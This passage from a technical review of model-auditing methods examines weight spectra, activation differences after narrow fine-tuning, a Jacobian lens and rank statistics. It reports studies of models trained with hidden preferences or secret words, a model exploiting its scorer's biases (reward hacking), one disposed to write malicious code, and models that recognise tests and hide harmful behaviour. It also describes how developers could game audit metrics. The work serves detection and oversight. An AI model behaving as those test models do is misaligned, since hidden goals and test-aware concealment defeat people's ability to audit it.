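In four series of image classifiers, ranking the models by $\hat\alpha$ gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with absolute Kendall rank correlations between 0.89 and 1.0. But three of the series had only four to six models, and a random ordering of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the accuracy ranking exactly. The models in each series also differ mainly in depth, so ranking them by number of layers might have worked about as well.

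The score failed on the first GPT, which Martin and colleagues describe as poorly trained on deficient data. They describe GPT2-small as a much better model with the same architecture. Yet $\hat\alpha$ was 7.01 for GPT, 9.62 for GPT2-small and 7.17 for GPT2-xl, the largest model in the series, so the worst model had the lowest, and therefore best, score. Many of GPT's matrices had unusually small largest eigenvalues, which lowered the weighted score even though their exponents were high. Martin and colleagues call this scale collapse and sensibly recommend examining the exponents and the largest eigenvalues separately. However, they could recognise the anomaly because they already knew which model was worse. They also urge caution when comparing very different architectures.

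*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) tested 28 metrics on 360 translation models and 51 pretrained language models. The team includes Martin and Mahoney, so this is not an independent check. Measures of the spectrum's shape predicted test performance better than norms did. One reason is that many older metrics are designed to predict the gap between training and test error. A model with 10% training error and a 5-point gap has 15% test error, whereas one with 20% training error and a 1-point gap has 21% test error, so the worse model has the smaller gap. Yang and colleagues warn that power-law fits can be unstable, and that no metric computed without data can be expected to track test error for all models.

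A simple case shows why spectra in particular cannot. Suppose someone shuffles the rows of one weight matrix, so that $W$ becomes $PW$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix. Since $P^\top P = I$,

$$(PW)^\top (PW) = W^\top P^\top P\, W = W^\top W.$$

The eigenvalues, exponent, norm and rank are all unchanged, but the next layer now receives each number in the wrong place, so the model will almost certainly output nonsense.

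### Later tests of weight spectra

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the strongest result for weight spectra. The researchers collected 499 open models and described each by the spectral exponents of its weight matrices, layer by layer. They predicted a model's benchmark scores by averaging the known scores of the three models with the most similar exponents. The average error was 1.95 points on MMLU and between 2.3 and 3.3 points on three other tests.

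The method needs a large pool of already tested models, and much of its success may come from recognising which models are related. The same exponents identified, with 98.4% accuracy, which of eight base models a derived model came from. But they also carry some information that distinguishes models within a family, because predicted and true rankings agreed significantly in seven of eight tests on fine-tuned Llama models.

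The exponents' stability is a serious weakness for an auditor. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with the same standard deviation as the weights themselves, the exponents' similarity to the original was still about 0.97, while LLaMA-7B, a separately trained working model, scored only 0.92. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the noisy model performed, but Altaf's much smaller random changes ruined a model's accuracy in mathematics. The nearest-neighbour method would probably give a model damaged by noise the same scores as the undamaged original. It might detect severe pruning, since removing 70% of the weights lowered the similarity to 0.40.

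Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a score from Bayesian statistics that uses only the final layer. With its free parameter set from the weights, and apart from a constant, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}},$$

and lower values should mean better models. Eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25 have means of 1.56 and 1, which gives a score of 0.22, while four equal eigenvalues give zero. The score's correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. If these are rank correlations, a random order of six would do at least as well about 9% and 5% of the time. Larger models usually score higher within such a family, so the number of parameters may well have been a better predictor.

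The score did not work for vision transformers or for models trained with dropout before the final layer. To follow image classifiers through training, Wilson and colleagues had to set the free parameter from the epoch with the lowest test error, which an auditor without test data could not do.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results is a wider problem. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) selects the best spectral metric separately for each combination of architecture and training method, using the same outcomes the metric is meant to predict. If 11 metrics were independent of each other and of the outcome, at least one would still have a rank correlation of at least 0.71 in absolute value across seven models about 64% of the time. A metric's correlation with the outcome can also change direction when researchers pool different groups, as *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*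 (2021) found. Suppose one family has two models with exponents of 2 and 3 and accuracies of 60% and 58%, and another has two with exponents of 5 and 6 and accuracies of 80% and 78%. A higher exponent goes with lower accuracy within each family but with higher accuracy across all four models.

There is no agreed healthy range for the exponent. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats exponents of 2 to 4 as well regularised, below 2 as a sign of over-fitting and rank collapse, and above 4 as under-trained. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses 2 to 6 as an example and warns that a favourable value does not guarantee good performance. Zhang and colleagues call layers with larger exponents over-trained, the reverse of the usual reading, although their own curves start high and fall during training.

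Weights can predict a model's accuracy very well in a narrow setting. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports an $R^2$ above 0.98 for small image classifiers, but the study used 120,000 trained networks with known accuracies. No comparable collection of large language models exists.

### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

An auditor who has the predecessor can subtract its activations from the new model's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

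$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right).$$

They read this vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a neutral prompt and recorded the words to which the model then assigned high probability. Second, they added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the first method produced words including "Culinary", and the second produced text about cake in response to a request for a joke.

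The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their training had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference for cats or a secret word. GPT-5 audited each model by trying to work out what it had learned, with or without access to the activation differences. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant roughly that GPT-5 had identified the broad topic, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

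| Auditing agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is good evidence that internals can reveal something ordinary prompting misses. The audit still relied partly on behaviour, because even the agent with no further prompts saw 20 pairs of answers, one in each pair with the added vector and one without. The differences also identify what a model was trained on, not whether its representations have degenerated.

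Rank statistics could miss these traces completely. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, the trace would be a shift in the mean activation. The covariance matrix, its effective rank and centred RankMe would not change, because all three are computed after subtracting the mean.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the model's predictions. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's and left the rest unchanged. This worsened prediction of the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested and improved prediction of ordinary text in two. As a control, they did the same along differences between randomly chosen base-model activations, which had little effect in those two models. A random vector would have been a weaker control, because most such directions may have little effect on later layers.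 They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting to training texts that all share one subject.

The main caveat is that these test models are artificial. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The 91% therefore applies to narrowly trained models, and an auditor should not expect it for a typical commercial release.

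### Reading the content of activations

Some methods try to identify what an activation represents. Researchers at Anthropic describe one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in a vector at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same position or later in the text, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

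$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each word. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write at some point, including words that never appear in its answer.

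The researchers applied the lens to two models that had learned to misbehave. The list included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code. In other evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had recognised a test, and suppressing those representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour.

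An auditor cannot determine a model's knowledge or goals from its activation geometry, because two models with identical geometry can differ in both. Suppose someone applied the same rotation to every activation vector in one layer and left the later layers unchanged. The lengths and angles would stay the same, and so would every eigenvalue, cosine similarity and effective rank. But a vector that had represented "reward" might now represent something else, and the later layers would probably produce nonsense.

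Reading content also has limits. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. An auditor also has to choose prompts that bring out the relevant representations, much as in a behavioural test. The researchers could recognise the telling words in the two trained models partly because they knew what the models had learned. Auditors would have to measure how often similar words appear in harmless models before using them as an alarm.

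### A snapshot of a statistic that has not settled

Even a correctly computed statistic can mislead if the auditor measures it only once. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) studied grokking in small networks trained on addition and multiplication modulo 59. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Truong measured the effective rank of the embedding matrix when test accuracy first reached 90%, then continued training to 200,000 steps.

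At the first reading, the rank was typically three to five times its later value. Two groups of networks, trained with slightly different limits on the size of their weights, had ranks of about 46 and 48 at that point. After further training, the first group settled at about 42 and never quite reached perfect accuracy, while the second settled at about 12. The later difference in rank went with a difference in learning that the first reading did not show.

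The fall in rank came about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the rise in accuracy. In a separate comparison, adding layer normalisation to a small transformer reduced the share of the fall completed by the time accuracy rose from 87% to 25%, so two designs could give very different readings at the same stage of learning. Long training was not a sufficient safeguard either, because in some networks the rank stayed near 22 for a while and then dropped to about 4. A developer who stopped at the first plateau would have recorded the wrong final value.

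These are tiny networks on artificial tasks, and in a transformer trained for longer the first reading was only 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Language models may have the same problem, because their rank also changes direction during ordinary training, but the size of the error will not carry over. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B was still producing repetitive text unrelated to its prompts, so a few lines of output would have identified an unfinished model more reliably than a single RankMe value.

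Truong also shows how a small sample can mislead. On addition, the rank correlation between the weight limit and the time of the fall was 0.95 across five limits but 0.29 across nine, and Truong withdrew the earlier interpretation.

### A minimum protocol

The failures described so far suggest what an audit report would need to contain before anyone could interpret its statistics.

1. A fixed probe set, chosen before the measurement, with the length of each text and whether a beginning-of-sequence token comes first. The sink rate of LLaMA3-8B, for example, depends heavily on the input.
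2. The layer, the exact formula, and any centring or rescaling of the vectors. Rescaling alone made an apparent collapse in Qwen3-0.6B disappear.
3. Results with and without the first token, and without any other token that has massive activations. Otherwise one long vector can hide the state of all the others.
4. A reference from the same architecture at a similar stage of training, preferably several models. Papamichalis and Ruane's rule for choosing an attention metric failed when they applied it to OPT-125M.
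5. Limits for both rises and falls, set in advance, with an allowance for the number of statistics tested. Damage can move rank in either direction.
6. The false-alarm rate on healthy models that played no part in setting the limits. Wang's rank alarm went off in all three healthy runs.
7. A causal check. The auditor changes the suspected component, makes an equally large change elsewhere as a control, and compares the effects on held-out loss.

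An auditor monitoring a run can meet most of these conditions, because the developer has the checkpoints and usually some earlier runs. Someone with a single unfamiliar checkpoint may be unable to meet the fourth, and cannot meet the fifth or sixth without a reference. The seventh requires only the weights and some text, but it depends on the model's predictions, so the protocol cannot establish harm without at least one measurement of behaviour in the broad sense.

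### How many alarms would be correct

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if damage is rare. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of checkpoints are damaged, and that an alarm detects 95% of these but also goes off for 5% of healthy ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common such damage is among released models. Of 1,000 checkpoints, 20 are damaged and 980 are healthy. The alarm goes off for 19 of the damaged ones and 49 of the healthy ones, so the share of correct alarms is

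$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{19}{68} \approx 28\%.$$

The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only one of the remaining 932 checkpoints is damaged. Such a detector could help auditors decide which models to test first, but rejecting every model it flags would discard 49 healthy models to stop 19 damaged ones.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common damage is. If 20% of checkpoints were damaged, 83% of alarms would be correct. If 2% were damaged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9% for even half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an auditor would need to test about 150 healthy models without a single false alarm. None of the studies of collapse in language models includes nearly that many.

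A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If held-out loss had the same error rates and the auditor acted only when both tests flagged a model, about 88% of those decisions would be correct. In practice the errors may overlap, because an unusual but healthy model could look abnormal on both measures.

### Changing the indicator without changing the model's quality

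If a statistic became a condition for release, developers would have a reason to improve the statistic itself. Some changes leave the model's outputs exactly as they were. Multiplying all the queries in a head by $a$ and dividing all the keys by $a$ has no effect on the attention scores, since

$$(a\,q_i) \cdot (k_j / a) = q_i \cdot k_j,$$

but it changes the norms of both weight matrices. The same adjustment to a head's value and output weights makes its value vectors longer or shorter at will. An auditor who wants to know whether a sink's value vector is short should therefore compare it with the other value vectors in the same head, because this ratio does not change.

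Other changes require training. A developer could add a penalty that pushes the statistic in the desired direction. Tokarchuk and colleagues did this to spread out a translation model's encoder vectors, with little effect on its scores. Adding variance in directions that later layers ignore would raise the effective rank without changing the predictions. Developers may also change an indicator for legitimate reasons. Gates and learned sink terms can suppress the usual attention sink without reducing quality, and mixing ordinary text into fine-tuning data weakens the traces that Minder and colleagues detected.

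The simplest way for a developer to manipulate the results is to choose among several seeds, layers and versions of RankMe and report whichever combination looks best. An auditor can prevent this by computing the statistics independently, on texts chosen after the developer has handed over the weights. Manipulation through penalties added during training is harder to detect, because the weights then actually produce the reported geometry.

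Statistics that are unaffected by rescaling are harder to manipulate, but they can still be insensitive to damage. Rescaling a matrix does not change Zhang and colleagues' exponents, and adding noise as large as the weights hardly changes them either.
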